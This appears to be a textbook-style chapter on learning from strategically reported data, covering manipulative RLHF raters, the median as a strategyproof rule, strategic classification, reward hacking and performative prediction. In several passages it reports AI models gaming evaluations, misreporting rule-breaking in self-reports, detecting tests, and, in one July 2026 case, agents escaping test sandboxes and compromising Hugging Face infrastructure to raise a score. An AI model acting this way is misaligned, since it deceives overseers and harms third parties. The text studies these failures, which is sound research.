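# Learning from data reported by parties with a stake in the outcome

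## What changes when the source of the data has a stake

Learning from sources with a stake in the outcome is a problem in both machine learning and mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people with private information and their own aims. Standard learning theory allows for mistakes in the training data, but not for people who choose what to report in order to influence the resulting model. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from retail. The fashion chain Zara predicts demand for each product at each store partly from store managers' requests. Popular items run short, and there is ample evidence that many managers have distorted their requests to get the stock they wanted.

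The learner is the party that collects reports and uses them to fit a model or make a decision, such as Zara's head office. A reporter is a person, organisation or AI model that supplies a report. Reporters have a stake if they gain or lose from the model, decision or score that their reports help to produce. Payment for the reporting itself does not count, so a rater on an hourly wage who does not care how the model turns out has no stake. Strategic reporting means choosing a report for its effect on the outcome rather than its truth.

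### Raters who want to steer an assistant

A company training an AI assistant on human judgements might hire raters, show them two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Most raters answer as well as they can, but some have strong political views and want the assistant to spread them. On a question about taxes, they pick the answer that favours their politics even when they can see that the other is more accurate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) is about this kind of rater. A rater who picks the unpopular answer because they sincerely find it better is honest, but their data may be identical to the dishonest rater's.

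The company turns the comparisons into an assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out in its usual form. It begins by fitting a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score $r$. The common assumption about how scores relate to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, under which a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

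$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. The fitting procedure selects the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The company then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

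A small bloc of raters can greatly change how often an assistant gives a particular answer. Suppose two answers on tax policy are equally good and honest raters split evenly between them, but one rater in ten always picks answer $a$ for its politics. Answer $a$ then wins 55% of the comparisons, and the fitted scores differ by $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. Halpern and colleagues give an idealised solution for the last stage, in which the odds of $a$ against $b$ grow by a factor of $e^{\beta(r(a)-r(b))}$, where $r$ is the fitted score and $\beta$ measures how strongly the training favours high scores. At $\beta = 10$, an assistant that initially gave the two answers equally often ends up giving $a$ about 88% of the time. The procedure doesn't detect the bloc because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, the usual method treats conflicting preferences as noisy observations of one common truth.

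### Four things a reporter can distort

Comparisons are only one kind of report. Research on strategic sources often starts from the features of a case, which are the facts a classifier takes as input, such as the income on a loan application. In the oversight of AI, the features are the behaviour a model shows its assessors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. An assessor may then measure the behaviour correctly and still learn little about what the model will do after release.

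The tax-policy raters distort labels and comparisons, which are judgements about a case. Language models also make such judgements. A model that grades answers may be grading some of its own, and the tendency to rate those higher than their quality warrants is called self-preference.

A developer might ask its engineers to forecast how likely a new model is to help somebody build a weapon, and hold back the release if the probability is high. An engineer whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason to report too low a number, while a colleague who wants the launch stopped has a reason to exaggerate the risk. If the developer does hold back the release, nobody finds out whose forecast was right.

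Reporters can also distort what they report about themselves. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking tasks with fixed rules. Every model it analysed sometimes broke the rules or tried to. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often said the action was permitted, which AISI thinks may reflect genuine misunderstanding. The result therefore shows that these self-reports are unreliable, but not that the models misreport strategically.

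### Why more data does not cure it

Collecting more scores reduces random error, but it doesn't reduce the bias when a fixed share of raters inflate their scores. If raters score an answer honestly, with independent errors that are zero on average and have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 100 scores has a standard error of 0.2, and the average of 10,000 scores has one of 0.02. If one rater in ten then adds 5 points on purpose, the average rises by half a point at either sample size, and the larger sample makes the wrong number look more precise.

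A single liar rating on a scale with fixed ends loses influence as the number of raters grows. But whatever gives one rater a reason to lie will usually give others the same reason, so the number of raters with a reason to lie grows along with the pool.

In RLHF, the incentive to misreport remains even with unlimited data. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, in the limit of infinitely many comparisons, standard reward fitting ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. Borda count is also a voting rule, and voting theorists have long known that voters can gain under it by misreporting their preferences.

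Averaging also fails to remove errors introduced by someone who wants to wreck the model. Researchers typically assume this adversary can change some fraction of the data to anything, then look for a method that holds up in the worst case. Hossain and Shah (2020), in *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression*, call the random model of error "too benign" and the adversarial one "too pessimistic", and place strategic reporting between them. A strategic reporter lies only when it serves their interests. As Chen and colleagues observe, a learner who gets the incentives right could therefore obtain clean data from the same people. This would not work with an adversary whose goal is to damage the model.

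But the learner has to know something about what the reporters want, and guessing wrong carries its own risk. *Adversaries With Incentives* (2024) describes a range of assumptions about incentives, from the adversarial problem, where the learner rules out no incentive, to ordinary training, where it allows for no strategic opponent. Against opponents who were actually strategic, training with a suitable set of possible incentives did much better than adversarial training, and it generally kept more accuracy on untouched data.

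Data can also be lopsided without anyone reporting strategically. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many raters have no settled opinion and form one on the spot from contextual cues. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistency was systematic and leaned in one direction. When they filtered out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. This could happen even if none of the raters had a stake in the outcome. Averaging helps only when errors are independent and centred on the truth, and many honest errors are neither.

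### How a model can have a stake

A language model has a stake in what it reports when its training reward or later use depends on the report, whether or not the model wants anything. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's report, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring reports more probable. If denying that it broke a rule scores better than admitting it, denials become more frequent. Selection has a similar effect without any further training. A developer who tests five versions and releases the one whose self-report lists the fewest problems may be picking the version that leaves the most out.

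*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) takes a payment scheme designed to make people answer honestly and uses the payments as a training reward for language models. A proof that honesty is a best choice for a paid participant then becomes a proof that an honest policy is a local optimum of training, meaning that small changes to the policy cannot improve it. Qiu, Carroll and Allen add that the incentive also applies to a model that reasons, while answering, about how to raise its evaluation score. Whether training reaches an honest policy from a dishonest starting point has to be tested empirically.

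A developer can also remove a stake. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a model first answers the user and then writes a "confession" about whether it followed its instructions. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a shortcut. Across tests built to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept. The separation covers only the training reward. If a company used confessions to decide which models to release, the models would again have a stake in what they confessed, because it would affect whether they were used.

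### Three raters and one number

The simplest remedy is a better rule for combining the reports. Suppose three raters have to settle on one number, such as how cautious the assistant should be about medical questions. They want 4, 5 and 9, and each prefers a result closer to their own value. If the company takes the mean of honest reports, it gets 6. The third rater can get the 9 they want by reporting 18, since $(4 + 5 + 18)/3 = 9$.

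If the company takes the median, honest reports give 5, and the report of 18 changes nothing because 5 is still in the middle. Any other report above 5 also leaves the median at 5, and a report below 5 only moves it further from the 9 that this rater wants. The rater who wants 4 likewise can't bring the median closer to 4, and the rater who wants 5 already has it.

The median is strategyproof, meaning that no reporter can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Formally, a rule $f$ is strategyproof if, for every reporter $i$, true value $y_i$, false value $y_i'$ and set of reports $y_{-i}$ from everyone else, reporter $i$ likes $f(y_i, y_{-i})$ at least as much as $f(y_i', y_{-i})$. Because the condition covers every possible $y_{-i}$, reporters don't have to guess what the others will report. Incentive-compatible is a broader term that also covers rules under which honesty is a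 best choice only when the others are honest too. Under those rules, a reporter who suspects the others of lying may have good reason to lie as well.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes using regret to measure how far a rule falls short of making honesty each reporter's best choice. A reporter's regret is the most they could have gained by lying, given what the others reported. If a rater's satisfaction is measured by how close the result is to the value they want, the third rater's regret is 3 under the mean and 0 under the median.

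Strategyproofness does not make a rule good. A rule that ignores the reports and always returns 5 is also strategyproof. The median does use the reports, but how far a report lies above or below it makes no difference. If the third rater had wanted 6 instead of 9, the result would still be 5. A company that wanted the mean of the true values has missed it by one point.

Sticking with the mean may not get the company any closer, though. If all the raters report strategically on a scale from 0 to 10, the third reports 10, the first responds with 0, and the second reports 5. The mean is then 5, and none of them can improve their result by changing their report. Hossain and Shah set out the general result, which for the plain average goes back to Renault and Trannoy. A stable outcome always exists, is unique, and equals what a certain strategyproof rule would have returned from honest reports.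 That rule takes the median of the reports and some fixed extra values, so it does not always match the ordinary median. For raters who want 4, 8 and 9, the manipulated mean settles at about 6.7, while the median is 8.

Judgements about whole answers are harder to protect from strategic misreporting than a single number. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that making RLHF fully strategyproof, so that no one can gain by misreporting their preferences, can make the result much worse.

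### What proofs, experiments and field data can establish

A proof of strategyproofness rules out every profitable lie, including those nobody has thought of, but only for reporters who fit its assumptions. The proof for the median assumes that raters always prefer a result closer to the one they want. A rater who wants 9 but prefers 4 to 6 doesn't fit this assumption. Qiu and colleagues first prove their result for participants who share the same prior beliefs, which they say is unrealistic, and then prove an approximate version for large and varied groups.

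Experiments can test whether such assumptions hold. The experimenter sets the stakes and knows the truth, and can therefore count the lies and see whether they stop when the rule changes. But an experiment cannot test a rule against lies that its subjects never tried. An and Du describe this problem for auction rules that neural networks learn from data. The designers search by computer for profitable misreports, but the search can miss the most profitable ones, so a rule that looked incentive-compatible in training can fail against a stronger search.

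In deployed systems the stakes are real, but the truth is usually unknown. Zara's head office sees what a manager asked for but not what the store needed. A company can see that its raters chose one answer on tax policy 55% of the time, but that could reflect a strategic bloc, a sincere minority or raters who were barely paying attention. To tell these apart, it needs evidence beyond the ratings, such as a rule change that altered what the raters stood to gain, or questions whose right answers it already knows.

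## Theory: inputs altered to win a favourable classification

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so an admissions office could improve its predictions by counting books. Once parents know this, they can buy books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from this example. Strategic classification means learning a classifier when the people it classifies can alter their features, by spending money or effort, to get a better result. The training labels are correct in this problem, and the distortion comes afterwards, when people who know the classifier alter their features in response.

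### A game with two moves

The learner moves first. It knows what it costs people to change their features, and it has some examples with correct labels. From these it builds and publishes a classifier $f$, which gives every possible set of features either $+1$ (accept) or $-1$ (reject). Each person then looks at $f$ and chooses which features to present. Someone whose true features are $x$ presents

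$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{y}\; \big[f(y) - c(x,y)\big],$$

where $c(x,y)$ is the cost of presenting $y$ when the truth is $x$. Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 on this scale. People whom $f$ already accepts stay as they are. Everyone else finds the cheapest features that $f$ would accept, and adopts them if they cost less than 2. The learner's payoff is the share of people it classifies correctly after these moves, $\Pr[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))]$, where $h(x)$ is the true label and depends on the original features. Economists call this a Stackelberg game: one side commits to a strategy and the other responds to it.

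Suppose an exam is meant to pass only candidates who would score at least 60 without cheating. For every candidate, faking one point is a twentieth as bad as passing is good, so candidates will fake up to 20 points if that lets them pass. This assumes that candidates who need exactly 20 points will fake them, even though they gain nothing overall. Hardt and colleagues assume they won't, which matters only for candidates exactly at the edge. If the learner sets the cutoff at 60, everyone with a true score of at least 40 passes. If it sets the cutoff at 80, only those with a true score of at least 60 pass, as intended.

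Candidates between 60 and 79 gain by misreporting under the cutoff of 80, so it isn't strategyproof in the way the median is. It works because the learner has allowed for the misreporting in advance, but the burden falls on the deserving candidates. Someone at 70 spends half the value of a pass on faking, and someone at 60 spends all of it. With one candidate at each mark from 60 to 79, the twenty of them spend the value of 10.5 passes to obtain 20 passes they already deserved. The cutoff of 60 leads to the same spending, but by the undeserving candidates between 40 and 59. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026) write in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* that nobody has yet found an adequate answer to this burden on people who would otherwise have been honest.

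Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) report in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* that some decision-makers prefer to hide the classifier because they believe this prevents errors caused by manipulation. Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust solution. Information leaks out, and outsiders can often infer the rule from its decisions.

### How much data the learner needs

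Hardt and colleagues prove their main guarantee for separable costs, which have the form $c(x,y) = \max\{0,\, c_2(y) - c_1(x)\}$. Buying books is an example, because going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra 50. With such costs, a cutoff on $c_2$ alone does as well as any other classifier, so the learner only has to find one number, as in the exam. With a moderate amount of data and computing time, it can get arbitrarily close to the best accuracy that any classifier could achieve against people who respond this way. That accuracy may still be poor. If books are so cheap that every family can buy enough to meet any cutoff, counting them is useless. For general costs, even getting close to the best accuracy is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method exists unless P = NP, and this remains true when the learner knows everyone's true label.

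Computing time aside, strategic behaviour also raises the amount of data required. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, replace costs with a list of the alternative features each person could present, at most $k$ of them. They show that any class of classifiers that is learnable from honest data is also learnable from strategic people, with a number of examples of order

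$$\frac{d \log k}{\varepsilon}$$

when the class contains a perfect classifier. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error the learner will tolerate and $d$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the class is. Ordinary learning needs about $d/\varepsilon$. A thousand possible disguises therefore multiply the data requirement by something like seven or ten. A learner that sees only the altered features can do equally well, because it can accept everybody during training, and then nobody has a reason to alter anything.

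That trick isn't available when every mistake counts from the start, and the worst-case number of mistakes then grows in proportion to $k$ instead of $\log k$ if the learner sees only altered features. In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) show that a learner can do better over short periods by choosing its classifiers partly at random. Over long periods, they prove that it can't beat the limit already known for learners that don't randomise.

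A learner that keeps revising its rule can be scored against two benchmarks. One is the fixed rule that would have done best on the reports the learner actually received. The other is the fixed rule that would have done best once people had adapted their reports to it. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2019) proves that these benchmarks can conflict. In the worst case, a learner whose average shortfall against one disappears over time keeps a constant average shortfall against the other. Good results on the data as received are therefore weak evidence that a rule holds up against gaming.

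### When only accepted cases get a label

A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) explains that this makes gaming worse, because the bank learns only from the people it accepts, and people alter their features to get accepted. One of the paper's algorithms accepts everyone for a fixed period, which yields honest features along with the repayment records, and then commits to a rule that allows for gaming. Its total loss compared with the best rule for honest applicants grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$, where $T$ is the number of applicants.

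Another of their algorithms reduces this to about $\sqrt{T}$ by learning only from reports that are certain to be honest. People who fake their reports move only far enough to reach the cutoff, so anyone well beyond it has not faked. But the bound includes a constant of about $(1-\delta)^{-d}$, where $d$ is now the number of features and $\delta$ is how far people can move. With 50 features and $\delta = 0.2$, that constant is about 70,000.

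Zhao, Mao and Liang (2025), in *Online Strategic Classification With Noise and Partial Feedback*, also allow for wrong labels. They assume the true rule is linear and each label flips at random, with a bounded probability that can depend on the features. Their algorithm still converges to the best classifier, and its total loss grows as $\sqrt{T}$, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Ignoring those, the average loss after a million applicants is about 0.1% per applicant, against 1% at the $T^{2/3}$ rate. If labels take effort to obtain rather than being missing, the learner can choose which ones to request. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) shows that the number of labels needed then grows only logarithmically as the target error shrinks, at least for linear rules and data spread evenly over a sphere.

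### Why neural networks lose some of their flexibility

Most of these results concern linear classifiers, which separate accepted from rejected cases with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. If everyone can move the same distance, the learner can shift the line by that distance and recover its original accuracy, as in the exam. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, show that this fails for curved boundaries. Everyone within reach of an accepted point ends up accepted, so the region that wins acceptance is made up of discs whose radius is the distance people can move. It can't contain a small island, a narrow strip or a sharp corner. As a result, even a neural network large enough to approximate any boundary on unaltered inputs can't approximate some boundaries when people alter their inputs strategically.

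Suppose the only people who should pass have a value of 50 on some feature, and for each of them there is one person at 49 and one at 51 who should fail. If everyone can alter their value by up to 20 in either direction, any rule that accepts the person at 50 also accepts at least one neighbour. No rule does better than rejecting everyone, which is right two times out of three, whereas a classifier could be right every time if nobody altered their value. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld prove that such cases exist in any number of dimensions. However, these alterations also prevent a classifier from drawing intricate boundaries, which may reduce overfitting.

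A learner that uses a neural network also has to predict how people would respond to it, and no simple formula gives the answer. The usual shortcut replaces the accept-or-reject decision with a smooth score and simulates a person changing their data step by step to raise it. Geary and colleagues instead search for the change that crosses the boundary with the least effort. On data about bank customers, the shortcut found a worthwhile change for 0.4% of cases and their method found one for 12.8%. Under gaming, training against the shortcut's predictions gave 67.6% accuracy, compared with 80.8% for training that ignored gaming. Their own training method reached 85.5% on that dataset and came first or joint first on seven of nine datasets, though on one of the others it trailed a simpler variant by more than 20 points.

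All the gaming in those tests was simulated. In *Strategic ML*, a tutorial on the field, Rosenfeld (2024) calls such experiments semi-synthetic because they combine real records with assumed behaviour. A field experiment in Kenya, described in "Experiments with people who gain by misreporting", is an exception.

### Gaming and improvement

In the cases so far, changing a feature has not changed the true label. But a candidate at 50 who studies hard enough to score 60 has also changed a feature in response to the exam, and now deserves to pass. Podimata's survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* separates the two cases by distinguishing causal features, which change a person's true label when they change, from proxy features, which are only correlated with it. Studying more makes a student better prepared for college, whereas moving to another school for a higher class rank may not.

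The learner can't tell from its original data which features are causal. Suppose 80% of children in homes full of books do well, and 50% of other children. The books may cause the success, in which case a family that buys them improves its child's chances. Or educated parents may both own books and help with homework, in which case buying books changes nothing. Both explanations fit the records equally well, but a school should encourage the purchase under the first and disregard it under the second. To find out which is right, it has to know what happens when somebody changes the number of books, for example by giving books to randomly chosen families. Following up families who chose to buy books would be less reliable, because they may differ from the rest in other ways.

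Mistaking real improvement for faking does harm, and so does mistaking faking for real improvement. The exam's cutoff of 80 is set as if every change in score were fake. A candidate who studies their way from 50 to 60 would still have to fake 20 points to pass, which would cancel out the whole benefit of passing, so they gain nothing by studying.

### Reward hacking as a strategic response

A language model in training is like the exam candidate, and its grader is like the exam. The grader, which may be a reward model, a set of automatic tests or a person, receives the model's answer (the features) and has to assess whether it is any good (the true label). Training might make answers longer because the model checks more of its claims, which is improvement, or because it pads the answers, which is gaming. A grader that favours length rewards both. Reward hacking is the usual name for getting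 a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that it is a predictable result of limited grading and not a bug that developers can patch. They adapt a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers neglect the parts of a job that the employer can't measure. An answer has $N$ kinds of quality, and the grader covers only $K$ of them. The model has a limited amount of effort to divide, with diminishing returns on each kind. The developer gives quality $i$ a weight of $w_i$ and the grader gives it $r_i$, but the model behaves as if the weight were

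$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the grader covers } i,\\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the grader, rather than the developer's real aims, drives the model's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that effort on the qualities the grader does not cover falls below the ideal and that the overall result is worse.

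Suppose a developer cares equally about how clear a research assistant's answers are and how well they are checked, but the grader sees only clarity. Let each quality grow with the square root of the effort spent on it, and set all the developer's and grader's weights to 1. At $\lambda = 0.5$, clarity gets 80% of the effort instead of half, and total quality drops by about 5%. At $\lambda = 0.9$, clarity gets 99% and total quality drops by about 23%. Raising the standard worked in the exam because everyone could fake the same 20 points, but giving clarity more weight here only takes more effort away from checking.

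The proof is sound, but much of its conclusion follows directly from the assumption that the grader adds no weight to the qualities it doesn't cover. Two further claims are weaker. Wang and Huang propose calculating a "distortion index", $D_i = \tilde w_i / w_i$, before deployment, and say that an index below 1 predicts too little effort on a graded quality. Their own model contradicts this, because whether a quality gets too little effort depends on how its index compares with the others. If the grader gives clarity a weight of 0.5 at $\lambda = 0.5$, the index for clarity is 0.75, yet clarity gets 69% of the effort because the index for checking is even lower.

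One overall score could cover every quality in their model, though they also reject this idea on the grounds that a single number covers a single dimension. The developer's objective is itself a single number, the weighted sum of the qualities, so a grader that reported this sum exactly would cause no distortion. The difficulty is getting a score to respond to each quality in the right proportion.

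Their argument about tools is more persuasive. Each tool a model can use adds something to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools give at least 55 things to check and 100 tools give at least 5,050. A developer who writes five checks per tool covers 91% of that minimum with 10 tools and 10% with 100. Coverage shrinks towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools. This calculation treats all checks as equally important, but a developer could start with those that matter most. Wang and Huang report no experiments, but they suggest giving the same model more and more tools and measuring the qualities that nobody grades. They also conjecture, without a full proof, that above some level of capability a model would start putting effort into making its answers harder to grade.

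### Searching for a grader's mistakes

If training exposes a grader's weak points, developers could look for them first. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) sets up a Stackelberg game to find weak points in preference models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Both players are language models. The preference models stay fixed and are not players, unlike the classifier in the game of Hardt and colleagues.

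The leader answers a prompt, and the follower reads both and writes an alternative answer. Five preference models, each trained on different prompts, then compare the two answers. The follower's reward rises with the variance of the five predictions, and the leader's falls with it. This disagreement stands in for error because no human verdict is available during training. Formenti and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium when it includes a penalty for drifting from the starting models. They also prove that their algorithm reaches this equilibrium when prompts and answers are few enough to list in a table. That proof does not cover the approximate version they use for language models.

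Disagreement among the five graders did carry some information about their errors. Another language model stood in for human raters, and by its judgments the graders' average verdict was wrong on 24.3% of all comparisons and on 40.6% of the tenth with the most disagreement. Of the trained players' comparisons, 9.6% were both flagged by the disagreement test and wrong, compared with 4.4% for the untrained players.

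But the untrained players produced more errors overall, 34.3% against 19.4%. Only 29.7% of the trained players' flagged comparisons were errors, so a developer paying for human labels would have found more mistakes per label by picking at random from the untrained players' comparisons. Those mistakes may include more near-ties, which matter less. When only clear reversals counted, the flagged share was 7.0% for the trained players and 2.6% for the untrained. The experiments used small models, and Formenti and colleagues have not yet shown whether correcting the errors makes a grader harder to exploit.

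### Where a trained model differs from an exam candidate

Setting the exam's cutoff at 80 requires knowing the cost of faking. If a faked point cost a fortieth of the value of a pass instead of a twentieth, anyone could add 40 points, and the cutoff would admit everyone with a true score of 40 or more. Rosenfeld lists fixed, uniform and known costs among the field's standard assumptions, and notes that learning can become impossible in the worst case if costs differ between individuals. For a language model, they surely differ between tasks. Claiming to have run a test is easy, while faking a proof that a computer will check is very hard. Wang and Huang would estimate $\lambda$ by comparing a model's behaviour with and without evaluation. That doesn't work if the model can distinguish tests from real use, an ability that the *International AI Safety Report* describes as increasingly common.

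A trained model also doesn't calculate a best response. Gradient descent, the usual training method, makes many small adjustments that raise the score. It can miss a trick that a calculating candidate would find, because reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the model has already tried. The theory is too pessimistic in this respect, but it is too optimistic about when gaming stops. A candidate stops faking on reaching the cutoff, whereas a model trained on a continuous score has no cutoff. Rosenfeld draws a similar contrast between strategic users, who change as little as they need to, and adversarial attackers, who push as far as their budget allows. Training can make a model behave like the attacker in this respect, even without any aim to do damage. The penalty for drifting from the original model limits how far this goes, but it doesn't distinguish gaming from improvement.

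The bank got its honest data by accepting everybody for a while. A developer who tests models to decide which are safe to release can hardly do the same, because releasing all of them to see which do harm would defeat the purpose of the tests.

The theory also needs a list of the ways features can change. Cohen and colleagues show that a learner can cope without knowing the true list if it has a finite set of candidate lists that includes the true one. If the number of possible alterations is unlimited, even very simple classes become impossible to learn. A model that can run code and use a network has options that nobody thought to list. Formenti and colleagues describe a case from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents in supposedly isolated environments. The agents exploited weaknesses in the test infrastructure to reach the public internet. To get a higher score, they then compromised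 part of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

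## Theory: models that change the data they are retrained on

If a hospital's model predicts that a patient will almost certainly die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If another model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses these examples to explain self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions. In both cases, the hospital trains its next model on outcomes that the current one helped cause.

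Performative prediction is learning in which deploying a model changes the data that the learner will test and retrain it on. This change can happen without any misreporting, but misreporting also causes it, because people who alter their features in response to a classifier change the data for the next one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a theory that covers both cases.

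### Stable and optimal models

The theory starts from a distribution map, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of the data that the learner will see after deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on a case $z$, its performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

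The parameters appear twice because changing the model changes both the predictions and the cases. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for its own data. Let $R(\theta,\theta')$ be the average loss of a model with parameters $\theta'$ on the data that deploying $\theta$ brings about. A stable model $\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}$ then satisfies

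$$R(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}},\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}) \le R(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}},\theta') \quad \text{for every } \theta'.$$

Retraining a stable model on the data it produces gives the same model back.

Suppose a popular website publishes $\theta$, its forecast of the probability that a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target. Backers prefer campaigns that seem likely to succeed, so the true probability is $0.3 + 0.5\theta$. The website starts with a forecast of 0.30, the success rate before it published anything. That forecast raises the rate to 0.45, so the website changes its forecast to 0.45, which raises the rate to 0.525. With further updates, the forecast approaches 0.6, where it would stop changing because a forecast of 0.6 produces a success rate of 0.6.

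The stable forecast of 0.6 is accurate, and its average squared error is $0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$. A forecast of 1 makes success 80% likely and is off by 1 in the remaining 20% of cases, so its error is only 0.20. For any forecast $\theta$, the error is $0.3 - 0.1\theta$, which falls as the forecast rises. A forecast of 1 therefore has the lowest error, even though it overstates the chance of success by 20 points, because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

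The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes two ways of reducing error, learning and steering. Learning fits the model to the data as they are, and steering changes the data to make them easier to predict. A forecast of 1 would have an error of 0.40 on the data produced by the forecast of 0.6, so it is a poor choice for a website that relies only on learning. Publishing a forecast of 1 changes the data, which reduces its error to 0.20.

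The website would have trouble discovering this. When it forecasts 0.6, 60% of campaigns succeed, and nothing in its records suggests that another forecast would do better. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that a learner can confirm that a model is stable from that model's data alone. To confirm that the model is optimal, the learner has to know how each other model would perform on the data that other model would produce. The two benchmarks for strategic classifiers in the previous section differ in the same way.

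### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

The sensitivity, $\varepsilon$, limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The strong convexity, $\gamma$, is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters change, and a high value means the data determine the best model precisely. The smoothness constant, $\beta$, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves by one unit.

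The proof compares two deployed models that are one unit apart. Their data differ by at most $\varepsilon$, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most $\varepsilon\beta$. Since the loss has a curvature of at least $\gamma$, the models that best fit the two sets of data are at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ apart. If this ratio is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together, and after $k$ rounds

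$$\|\theta_k - \theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{k} \|\theta_0 - \theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\|.$$

For the crowdfunding forecasts, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\gamma = \beta = 2$, so the ratio is 0.5. The distance to 0.6 does halve each time, from 0.30 to 0.15 to 0.075. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if the loss is not strongly convex, if it is not smooth, or if the sensitivity is too high.

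Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models lie within $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of each other, where $L$ bounds how much the loss changes when a data point moves by one unit. The two models are therefore close when people barely respond to the model. For the crowdfunding forecasts, the bound is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the actual gap is 0.4.

When several models are stable, retraining can also stop before it reaches the best one. In the exam from the previous section, candidates can fake up to 20 points, and only those with a true score of at least 60 should pass. Suppose there is one candidate at each true score, and the examiners later find out who deserved to pass. They start with a cutoff of 60 and change it only if a different cutoff would have made fewer mistakes on last year's data. In the first year, 21 candidates present a score of exactly 60, and 20 of them are undeserving,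 so the examiners raise the cutoff to 61. Candidates then fake their way to 61, and the cutoff keeps rising. At 70, the group at the cutoff consists of 10 undeserving and 11 deserving candidates. Raising the cutoff again would have excluded more deserving candidates than undeserving ones, so the examiners keep it at 70 and go on passing the 10 undeserving candidates. A cutoff of 80 would also be stable and would make no mistakes, but retraining never reaches it.

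### Accurate forecasts that explain nothing

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, because publishing a forecast changes the economy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount the answer that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave in 1954. If the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast comes true after publication. On a square graph of outcome against forecast, with the same scale on both axes, a continuous curve from the left edge to the right edge must cross the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast.

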